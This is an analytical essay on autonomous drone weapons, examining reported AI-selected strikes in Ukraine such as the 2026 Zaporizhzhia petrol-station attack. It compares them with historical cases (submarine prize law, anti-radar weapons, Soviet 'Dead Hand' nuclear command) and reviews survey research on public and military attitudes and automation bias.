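Most early reports of weapons that chose their own targets now look doubtful. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya wrote that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which it described as able to attack without a data link, had attacked retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked without a data link or killed anyone. Commentators made similar claims about Russia's Lancet, though its combat videos are consistent with an operator choosing the target and software tracking it. Ukraine's Punisher flies by itself to coordinates that people give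 it. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, was already sceptical of headlines about swarms that hunted independently.

A more specific claim became public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian forces put drones into a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, and the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a one-off test and quotes the drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". He also said that the drones had no connection and sent no video, so somebody else must have watched the result. That person's account would be better evidence than the maker's.

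The evidence is better for the V2U, a Russian drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead, because Ukraine has recovered some of them. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found no communication parts for an operator to control the drone, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to use visual markings to coordinate in groups.

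Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, said in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day and training their AI in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, far below 1 per cent of the number of drones Ukraine uses. It is unclear how a drone without a link would send back training data.

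Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande define end-to-end autonomy as a drone's ability to receive a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition is much looser, and the V2U meets it if the Ukrainian analysis is right.

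Target recognition remains a weak point. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that pilots could see. A National Guard programmer pointed to the cameras as a cause. Detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels wide, and good thermal sensors are expensive for a drone that flies once. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. But a model's certainty score for an image does not measure how often its identifications are correct in combat.

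For civilians, false alarms matter more than misses, and the share of targets that are false alarms depends heavily on where the drone flies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software marks 80 per cent of military vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian ones. Among 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, it marks 40 military and 2.5 civilian ones on average, so about 6 per cent of its targets are civilian. On a road with 50 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it marks 40 military and 25 civilian ones, and the civilian share rises to 38 per cent. A test near an evacuated front-line town would therefore be a poor guide to how the same drone performs over a city.

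### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had concluded that nobody was steering the drone and that software had selected its final target.

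The drone, a simple fixed-wing Molniya, was flying in a group of about six. Operators had sent it to that petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On the last stretch its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the object to hit. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks.

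Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, sets out the evidence, and each piece supports a different part of the conclusion.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Nobody could steer them or call off the attack | Whether the drone that killed the three was built the same way |
| None of the group was transmitting radio signals | No pilot was watching live video by radio | Whether the receivers covered every frequency |
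| Terrain images on the onboard computer | The drone could follow its route by camera | Who or what chose the target |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone had the computing power to recognise objects | Whether it did more than navigate |
| Unencrypted code showing the kinds of target | Software could recognise and attack types of object | How well it worked, and whether outside experts would read the code the same way |

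The code is the most important item in the table, because everything else would also fit a drone that only navigated by camera to a fixed point. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars.

Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so that drone's design is partly a reasonable inference from the other drones. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to the article.

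If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the city, the petrol station, the time of the attack and the kinds of object to hit. They also chose to launch a weapon they could not call back. They left the software to find a propane tank at the station and steer into it.

The drone hit a building on the way, so the deaths did not result from the software mistaking a person for a tank. A Russian pilot with a working camera might have flown around the building and set off the propane, with worse results. But a pilot could also have seen people at the station and turned away, and nobody had that chance once the drone was in the air. The same is true of a Shahed flying to fixed coordinates. The Zaporizhzhia attack was new in that software picked the final object by type. However the attack is judged legally, people made most of the choices that put those three people in danger.

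Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower claim is safer, because Russia had been flying V2Us for more than a year by then and it would be surprising if none of them had killed anyone.

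Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets for attacks in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza says nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

### Interceptors and the need for speed

Speed is the main reason for automating interceptor drones. Bondar's interviewees reported delays of two to three seconds in the signal between an FPV drone and its pilot. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 metres in that time, so the pilot would be steering toward a place it had already left. Euromaidan Press reports that both armies now field interceptors that lock on to their targets and pursue them. This removes the signal delay from the chase, but a person can still choose the target. Ukraine's remote interceptor pilots do this from far behind the front.

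Human approval of each interception is too slow only in some situations. If an approval takes ten seconds, one person can approve 60 interceptions in ten minutes, and an army can handle a raid of 200 drones in that time by assigning four people. But an enemy FPV drone that appears 300 metres from a trench arrives in about 11 seconds, and adding staff would not give the defenders more time.

The Fourth Law's plans include a defence for this case, in which sentry drones in front of the trench watch the sky and launch themselves at whatever is coming. The software has to act without waiting for approval because there is so little time. The danger to civilians is smaller than in an attack on ground targets because the software looks for small aircraft near a trench, but a sentry drone could hit a friendly drone, and falling debris can hurt people.

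The need for speed explains much less about drones that attack ground targets. A pilot chasing a car needs help in the last few seconds, and terminal guidance provides it. A petrol station does not move, so the need for speed cannot explain why software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia.

### What drove the changes

Jamming explains most of the automation now in wide use. Terrain matching replaces satellite signals that jammers block, and terminal guidance carries a drone through the jamming around its target. Bondar gives four reasons why FPV strikes fail: the difficulty of flying, jamming, terrain that blocks radio waves, and moving targets. Danger to the pilot appears there only as one of the stresses that cause mistakes. The more recent interviews in Euromaidan Press, however, treat pilot safety as a separate benefit of autonomy. They mention Rubicon as well as jamming, the shortage of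 operators and their uneven skill.

Terminal guidance does little to hide a pilot during any one flight. If the drone flies for ten minutes and locks on 36 seconds before impact, the pilot must still transmit for 94 per cent of the flight. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, found that machine-vision drones generally need some communication with the operator.

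It can still protect crews by reducing the number of launches. At a success rate of 15 per cent, a crew launches six or seven drones for each hit, but at 75 per cent it needs only one or two. The crew's exposure per hit falls by four fifths, and a person still chooses every target. But a crew with better drones may attack more targets and spend just as long in danger.

The shortage of people explains the interest in groups of drones and part of the appeal of guidance modules, which soldiers can learn to use in 30 minutes to a day. Bondar found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to remove soldiers from direct combat, mainly because Russia has far more soldiers. Attacks on crews worsen the shortage, so they indirectly drive some of this automation.

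The V2U, the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia and the ten drones at Chasiv Yar have no link at all, so they send no signal that leads back to a pilot. The hunting of operators could directly explain this design, but so could severe jamming, and Bondar's account of the V2U emphasises that it can fly where jamming denies other drones their signals. The timing doesn't settle the question. Rubicon is an unlikely cause, because the Chasiv Yar test took place around the middle of 2024 and Russia founded Rubicon that August. But other Russian units were already endangering crews by then.

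Russia has added a live link to the Shahed, which suggests that it values a human pilot where the link works. That makes jamming the more likely reason that Russia left the link out of the V2U. But a Shahed's pilot can sit deep inside Russia, while the radio of an ordinary front-line drone would put its crew at risk.

On this evidence, attacks on operators explain little of the automation that armies use in large numbers, and at most part of the software target selection that is still rare. A record of where Russia flies the V2U could help show why it uses the drone. If Russia flies it mainly where jamming is heaviest, jamming is probably the reason. If Russia flies it mainly where Ukraine kills the most Russian crews, attacks on operators become a much better explanation. Beskrestnov mentioned only "several different areas of the front".

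## Earlier weapons whose controllers were exposed

Before drone crews, other people also became easier to kill because they were controlling a weapon or obeying a rule about its use. Submarine captains had to surface to warn merchant ships. Air-defence crews had to switch on radars that a missile could follow to its source, and nuclear commanders had to survive long enough to give an order. Their armed forces' responses give some idea of how often exposure leads to automation, and how well rules hold up under this danger.

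### Submarines and the duty to surface

Under prize law, the traditional rules for capturing ships at sea, a warship could attack another warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. According to *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (Abbatiello, 2016), the warship could take the sailors aboard, send some of its own crew to sail the captured ship to a friendly port, or put the sailors in lifeboats close to land. A submarine had no room for prisoners and few sailors to spare. It also had to surface for the inspection, which made it easy to see and hit.

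Britain made surfacing more dangerous for submarines during the First World War. It put guns on merchant ships, and even a lightly armed one could outgun an early German submarine (Karau, 2023, *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*). British ships also flew neutral flags. In November 1914 Winston Churchill, who then headed the navy, ordered a steamer with hidden guns to trap a submarine off Le Havre. *Pantomime at Sea* (Stewart, 2021) describes how the crews of these decoys, later called Q-ships, pretended to panic. Some men rowed away clumsily, at least once with a stuffed parrot in a cage, while the gunners stayed hidden until the submarine came close.

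On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where its submarines would sink ships without warning. Karau treats the British measures as one cause of the declaration and the blockade as its justification. Germany wanted to answer the blockade, and it was also reacting to a danger it expected rather than to losses from decoys, since no Q-ship sank a submarine until 24 July.

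Submarines still surfaced after Germany dropped the rule, because they carried few torpedoes and a captain might prefer to sink a small steamer with his deck gun. In April 1917, when Germany was again sinking ships without warning, U-93 surfaced near the decoy HMS *Prize*, which badly damaged it.

Germany twice resumed restraint because the United States threatened it. After a submarine attack on the liner *Arabic* killed three Americans in August 1915, Germany forbade attacks on passenger liners. In April 1916, after another attack injured Americans aboard the *Sussex*, it ordered its navy to follow prize law. Compliance between the two orders was poor. Hansard (1916), the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, reports a minister's count of 37 unarmed British merchant ships that submarines had torpedoed without warning in the past year. Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the main German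 fleet, recalled his submarines in 1916 rather than send them against merchant ships under prize law.

Obeying the rule was as dangerous as ever, but it held for about nine months because the United States, a powerful neutral country, threatened serious consequences for breaking it. In the example at the start, this threat raised *h*, the weight that the attacker gives to wrongful harm.

Germany's naval staff then calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months would force Britain to surrender before American troops could make a difference. It resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917. According to the German figures that Abbatiello gives, submarines met the target, sinking an average of about 636,000 tons a month from February to July, but the navy had badly misjudged what other countries would do. The United States declared war in April, and Britain organised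 its ships into escorted convoys and did not surrender.

### From the 1936 Protocol to Nuremberg

Governments tried to restore the rule after the war, as Mallison and Mallison recount in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. A 1922 treaty would have let courts punish violators as if for piracy, even if they had acted on orders, but France refused to ratify it and it never took effect. The 1930 London Naval Treaty contained a milder version, which a 1936 protocol made permanent. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was safe and land or another ship was near.

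Germany accepted these terms and, according to Hansard (1935), was willing to do so whether or not every other power did. Its navy copied the Protocol into the code it gave to submarine commanders. The restraint lasted about six weeks, and by 17 October 1939 Germany had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.

Britain's preparations for submarine attacks without warning made such attacks more likely. Its 1938 handbook for merchant captains allowed them to fire first at a submarine if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking without warning, and later instructions told them that the enemy had. Merchant ships also reported submarines by radio, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning gave the ship time to call for help. A German standing order, reproduced by the U-boat Archive, warned U-boat captains that such reports went out quickly, that pursuers and decoys would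 follow, and that English ships had instructions to ram. It advised captains to leave the area once their presence was known.

The United States had championed the old rules for a generation. On 7 December 1941, right after the attack on Pearl Harbor, its navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The navy's lawyers knew this violated the Protocol and had prepared justifications, according to Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*.

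The *Laconia* incident shows how an attack on people showing restraint can end the restraint. On 12 September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the troopship *Laconia* and found that it had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The captain called for help in uncoded radio messages and promised not to attack any ship that came, if nobody attacked him. Other submarines joined him and towed lifeboats toward Africa. Four days later an American bomber attacked U-156 while it was towing survivors under a red-cross flag. On 17 September Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, forbade his captains to rescue survivors, except those with useful information. Mallison and Mallison believe that the rescue would have worked without the bombing, and consider the American officers prima facie guilty of a war crime.

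The Nuremberg tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships. It did find that sinking neutral ships without warning in large "operational zones" had violated the Protocol, but it did not base his ten-year sentence on this, because the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) still lists the Protocol as in force, with 53 parties.

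Mallison and Mallison doubt that the rule collapsed. The lawyers who drafted it in 1930 recorded that a ship taking part in hostilities did not count as a "merchant vessel", and by 1940 almost every ship in the Atlantic was helping one side's war effort. Robert Tucker, whose reading they reject, held that the Protocol covered merchant ships generally and that conduct in the Atlantic fell far below that of the First World War. If Mallison and Mallison are right, the rule survived only because it protected almost nobody. A rule on human control could become similarly ineffective if states keep its wording but narrow what counts as an autonomous weapon.

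The protection of survivors was firmer, at least in court. In March 1944 the German captain Heinz Eck sank the steamer *Peleus* and spent about five hours attacking the survivors and wreckage with machine guns and grenades. His lawyers argued that he had to remove traces that would give away his submarine. But an experienced captain called by the defence testified that the approved way to avoid being found was to leave at high speed. A British court sentenced Eck and two of his officers to death. The danger to his crew was real, but it did not excuse killing people the law protected, and he had another way to reduce it.

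### Why this restraint failed when others held

Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares the submarine rule with two other restraints from the years between the wars, on bombing civilians and on using chemical weapons. Germany abandoned the submarine rule within weeks of the start of the Second World War, though its specificity and wide support might have suggested that it would last the longest. In contrast, Britain and Germany never used poison gas against each other in battle during the war.

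Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning each military service's beliefs about the right way to fight. Germany's submarine force expected to win by sinking merchant ships. The British navy saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet, and was slower to abandon restraint. Gas suited neither country's idea of how to fight a war. In his account, international rules mattered mostly where they matched what the service already wanted to do.

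Fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation of the restraint on gas, since each side could have answered in kind within days. Germany had much less to fear from retaliation at sea, because Britain's surface fleet had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans. The American case also fits Legro's argument poorly, since the US Navy had built its plans around battleships too, yet it dropped the submarine rule on its first day at war. Culture probably played a part, with retaliation and opportunity mattering more than he allows.

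If he is even partly right, the people in drone forces matter as much as the treaty text. Rubicon and Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces built their reputations on skilled pilots, and officers who rose by flying drones may be reluctant to let software choose targets. Officers in a force that recruits mainly programmers might be less so.

The comparison with drones is seriously limited, though, because a human captain still chose the ship and fired the torpedo after navies dropped the submarine rule. The case is evidence that a rule can give way when obeying it is dangerous (step 6 of the argument), but it doesn't show whether removing the human is the easiest response (step 5). The submarine rule was also harder to follow. A captain had to surface, wait and find a safe place for dozens of sailors, whereas a drone crew with a working link might need only a one-second message to approve an attack.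 Without a link, the drone crew's position is much more like the captain's.

### Radars that missiles could follow home

The SA-2 missiles that North Vietnam fired at American aircraft needed a ground radar to track their targets and guide them. The radar's beam revealed its position, and an anti-radiation missile could follow the beam to the antenna. From 1965 the US Air Force sent specialised aircraft, called Wild Weasels, to hunt the radars.

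According to ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, the United States lost one aircraft for every ten SA-2s fired in 1965 before Wild Weasel missions began, and one for every 48 by 1968. Jammers carried by American aircraft must account for some of the drop in losses per missile. But radar crews also switched off their radars when they only suspected Wild Weasels were nearby, so the Wild Weasels could protect a raid without hitting anything.

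Air-defence crews who switched off their radars protected themselves as well as the attacking aircraft. In Bosnia on 9 September 1995, 30 NATO aircraft attacked Bosnian Serb air defences, firing 33 anti-radiation missiles at seven sites. Ripley reported for Flight International that they destroyed no missile battery because the crews had shut down their radars. The only air-defence radars that NATO confirmed destroying in that campaign were hit by laser-guided bombs.

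Serbia did the same on a larger scale when NATO bombed it over Kosovo in 1999. Its crews dispersed, kept moving and used their radars selectively, according to RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) ("SEAD" is the suppression of enemy air defences). They shot down only two aircraft, but Air Power Australia notes that they were still firing missiles on the last day of the war, and that they also used optical trackers, which emit nothing. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that an American anti-radiation missile would continue toward the place where it last detected a radar, but many batteries survived by keeping their radars off. These silent batteries were useless against the aircraft overhead, but because they survived, NATO had to keep flying suppression missions long after it had planned to use those aircraft for other work.

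Serbian commanders also passed authority downward. According to a historical account from Edwards Air Force Base, battalion commanders could decide for themselves when to fire, which let the force spread out and take opportunities as they arose. Armies under emission control similarly rely on mission orders.

Automation would have given the Serbian crews little protection, because a battery run entirely by software would have needed the same radar, and NATO's missiles would have followed the beam just as well. The crews therefore had little reason to adopt it, and their use of human operators is not evidence of a principled attachment to human control. A drone pilot is exposed by the control signal, which the pilot cannot switch off in mid-flight as the Serbs switched off their radars, but which onboard software can replace.

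### The Harpy, an automated radar hunter

The attackers in this contest went furthest with automation. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed in the late 1980s, flies to an area its users have chosen, circles for hours, and dives on a radar whose signal matches its stored descriptions, without anyone approving the particular target. It is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, and it was in service decades before the drones at Zaporizhzhia.

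The Harpy gives step 5 some support. Wild Weasel crews had to fly within range of the missiles they were hunting, and a machine could do part of that work without risking a crew. But the target was also unusually easy to describe in software, because few civilians operate radars built to guide anti-aircraft missiles, and these radars can be identified by their transmissions. The Harpy cannot detect whether people have taken shelter beside the antenna, which matters more when the battery is in a town than when it is isolated.

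A radar crew can defeat the Harpy by switching off the radar, as the Serbs did, because the Harpy has nothing to attack if it can't detect a signal. Its successor, the Harop, added a camera and a data link so that an operator can find a target that isn't emitting and call off the attack at the last moment. Russia later made a similar change to the Shahed.

A loitering weapon could use the same technique against drone crews, homing on their control signals without needing a pilot of its own. The exposure of operators may therefore push the side attacking them toward autonomy, as well as the side losing them. Such a weapon would have more trouble than the Harpy does telling soldiers from civilians, since farmers, journalists and rescue workers also fly drones by radio, sometimes on the same frequencies.

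### Nuclear command and the always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the central problem of nuclear command the "always/never dilemma." Leaders want their weapons *always* to work when they order an attack and *never* to go off otherwise, but measures that secure one tend to weaken the other. If a missile needs a code from the president, an enemy can disable it by killing the president. If the officers beside the missile hold the code, killing the president achieves less, but those officers could launch without an order. Making a drone wait for human approval also helps prevent unauthorized attacks, but it lets an enemy stop authorized ones by jamming the drone's communications.

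Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, spent much of his career studying how fragile command systems were. Blair (2014) describes secret American studies, since declassified, which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders, an attack strategists call decapitation.

American presidents responded by giving launch authority to more people. In the mid-1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In late 1959 he approved broader instructions so that top commanders could respond rapidly, as documents in the Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) show. The conditions were narrow. The instructions to the head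 of the bomber force, published in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covered a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States had in fact occurred and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Parallel instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. The plan covered the loss of the leadership, but it still allowed an attack to be stopped if the weapons had crews who could turn back.

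The Soviet Union faced the same threat and chose differently. It built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how it worked from interviews with people who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This enables the station to act on its own.
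2. Electronic devices at the station register whether communication with the general staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station forms a launch order and sends it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. Those rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, transmit the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which can launch without any action by their local crews.

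Blair wrote that a small team at the station still had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was automated. The Soviets tested the chain on 13 November 1984 with two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. How much the system left to people is still disputed. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, notes that experts had long thought an officer in a deep bunker had to approve the launch, but that later interviews raised the possibility of a fully automatic version. Smith adds that some former officials doubted whether the Soviets ever fully deployed the system.

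The system required both a lost connection and a nearby explosion, but a single accidental nuclear explosion near the war room could have cut the connection and set off the detectors at the same moment. The safeguard was therefore weaker than two independent checks, which would fail together only one time in a million if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading (an invented figure). The main protection was the people who decided whether to switch the system on, and they would have made that decision in a crisis, when mistakes are most likely.

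Blair attributes the difference between the two countries to politics, since delegating launch authority to officers was "anathema" in a Soviet system built on control from the top. Leaders in both countries were exposed, but only the Soviet Union, which distrusted its subordinates, turned to a machine. This fits Legro's account of the submarines better than it fits the simple idea that danger leads to automation. It also suggests a motive for autonomous drones unrelated to protecting pilots, because a government that fears disobedience may prefer weapons that don't rely on people to obey its orders.

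Perimeter's builders told Wired, in interviews quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that its purpose was to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The builders had an obvious interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound. The alternative was launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. Both superpowers adopted it, and it could start a war over a faulty sensor. Automating retaliation may therefore give leaders more time to judge whether an attack is real.

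Both countries also spent heavily on keeping people in command. The Soviets dug deep bunkers, and in 1993 Russia was still building command posts with hardened antennas in the Urals. From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept a general aboard an airborne command aircraft around the clock. To guard against unauthorised use, President Kennedy ordered coded locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. However, Blair found in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so the locks did not keep the decision in civilian hands everywhere.

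A nuclear state can spend almost anything to protect the few links it needs for a decision it hopes never to make, while an army with thousands of drone crews decides to attack every few minutes. No government has used Perimeter or Eisenhower's instructions in a war, so they show what governments planned but not how the plans would have worked.

### The conditions under which control survived

Three things seem to have helped preserve restraint or human control: a workable alternative to giving it up, an interest that the enemy or a powerful outsider shared, and money for protected links.

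| Case | Workable alternative | Shared interest | Protected links | Who decided in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Poor, since the captain had to surface or let the ship go | Only while the United States threatened war | Could not help, because the danger came from surfacing | The captain, with fewer rules |
| Air-defence radars | Good: silence, movement, optical tracking | None | Little help, since the radar itself gave the crew away | A local commander |
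| Nuclear command | Good but very expensive | Strong, since an accidental launch threatened both sides | Heavy spending | Leaders, with delegated officers or Perimeter in reserve |

These three cases suggest that the survival of human control depends most on whether there is a workable alternative to giving it up. The radar crews shared no interest with NATO but kept human control because radar silence worked and software would not have helped them. Submarine captains had a clear rule with broad support, but their governments abandoned it when captains could obey it only by taking a serious risk or letting the ship escape. Three cases chosen for their resemblance to the present one cannot show how often control survives.

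Drone forces have better alternatives than the submariners did, since fibre-optic cable, relays and remote piloting can protect a pilot without ending his control. But the two sides' shared interest in keeping humans in control is much weaker than in the nuclear case. Russia gains when a Ukrainian pilot dies, and it has no special reason to want the next drone to have a human behind it. An outsider might apply pressure instead, as the United States did to Germany in 1915 and 1916. Ukraine depends on foreign money, components and satellite links, so its suppliers could make human approval a condition of their help. Russia's suppliers have similar leverage over Russia, though they may not want to use it. Such pressure can also fail. The threat of American intervention restrained Germany only until its naval staff persuaded the government that Germany could win before the Americans arrived.

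## Experiments and surveys on troop protection and human oversight

Foreign suppliers will insist on human approval only if their governments and voters care about it, and those governments and voters may care less once they hear that autonomous weapons would save soldiers' lives. Survey experiments test this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same weapon. Laboratory experiments help estimate how many of a machine's mistakes a person approving its targets would catch.

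### How far troop protection changes public opinion

*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment that Horowitz had just published in *Research & Politics*. He told some American respondents that autonomous weapons would protect US troops. He also told some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Among respondents who heard no such argument, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. The sample was not representative, but these baseline figures resembled those from an earlier survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter.

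In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people only reasons to favour the weapons and never mentioned civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz answered that he was testing how firm the opposition was against arguments a government might use. His experiment is therefore a guide to what happens when a government makes its case and nobody replies, which may be fairly common in wartime. The size of the effect is less clear. Carpenter writes that half of the respondents stayed strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in opposition from 48 per cent.

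Her own survey, from 2013, asked Americans to explain their views on autonomous weapons in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect their own side's forces, and few mentioned civilians. One respondent, quoted in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, said, "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person." Yet military personnel, veterans and their families, who had the most to gain from this protection, opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did. In 2013, however, hardly any American soldier had reason to fear that a control link would reveal his position.

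Concern for civilians also affects opinion. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found in two American surveys that moral conviction was common, but that some people's attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons protected civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is some reason to doubt that facing an invader is enough to make a public accept autonomous weapons, though reading about an aggressive state is very different from being attacked by one.

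In the largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The survey did not mention troop protection. Respondents in every country rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but only Britain's average for it, 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, fell below the midpoint. The question described a defensive system, which is easier to accept than a drone looking for soldiers in a village. But governments that supply weapons or components can't assume that their voters will demand human approval as a condition of supply.

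None of these surveys included Ukrainians. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. Complete distrust was associated with support only about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale than complete trust. Ukrainians might be much more willing to remove the human, since their relatives fly the drones. But most of the fighting is in Ukraine, so they would also suffer much of the harm from the software's mistakes.

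### What officers say they would accept

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed nearly a hundred senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He describes the results in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a war against a strong opponent. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including how lethal, autonomous and accurate the technology was and how many deaths it caused or prevented. The officers then rated how much they would trust the technology as a partner.

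The surveyed officers' trust rose when the technology protected friendly forces, spared civilians and contributed to the mission. It fell sharply when the technology used lethal force autonomously, even though such weapons supposedly protect troops best. However, the sample was small and not representative, and officers might trust a weapon to work without being willing to order its use. The survey also took place ten months before Russia founded Rubicon.

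One officer wrote that he would accept civilian casualties if the technology "saves at least as many US soldiers". The number of civilian deaths his rule allows depends on what the autonomous drone replaces. To apply the rule to the earlier example, suppose a crew has four members and each launch carries a 0.002 chance of losing all of them. Replacing that crew with an autonomous drone saves eight soldiers per thousand launches on average, so the rule allows up to eight extra civilian deaths. If the autonomous drone instead replaces one that a pilot flies over a safe remote link, it saves no soldiers and the rule allows no extra civilian deaths.

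Support for protecting troops is therefore not the same as support for removing human control. To separate the two, a survey would have to include a remotely piloted weapon that protects troops as well as an autonomous one does. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, compared a remotely controlled drone with an autonomous one, but it tested concerns about accidents, responsibility and dignity, not the danger to the pilot.

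Younger soldiers may be more accepting of AI. Lushenko repeated his survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 American officer cadets. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The inaccurate systems produced more false alarms, which can lead to civilian deaths.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

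Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies, often without checking it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

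Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. For AI advice, the rate was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among those with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a pilot who has spent a day learning a new guidance module may trust it more than a novice or an expert would.

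But changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who claimed to know more.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), used the same task to look directly at mistakes. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment. It used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

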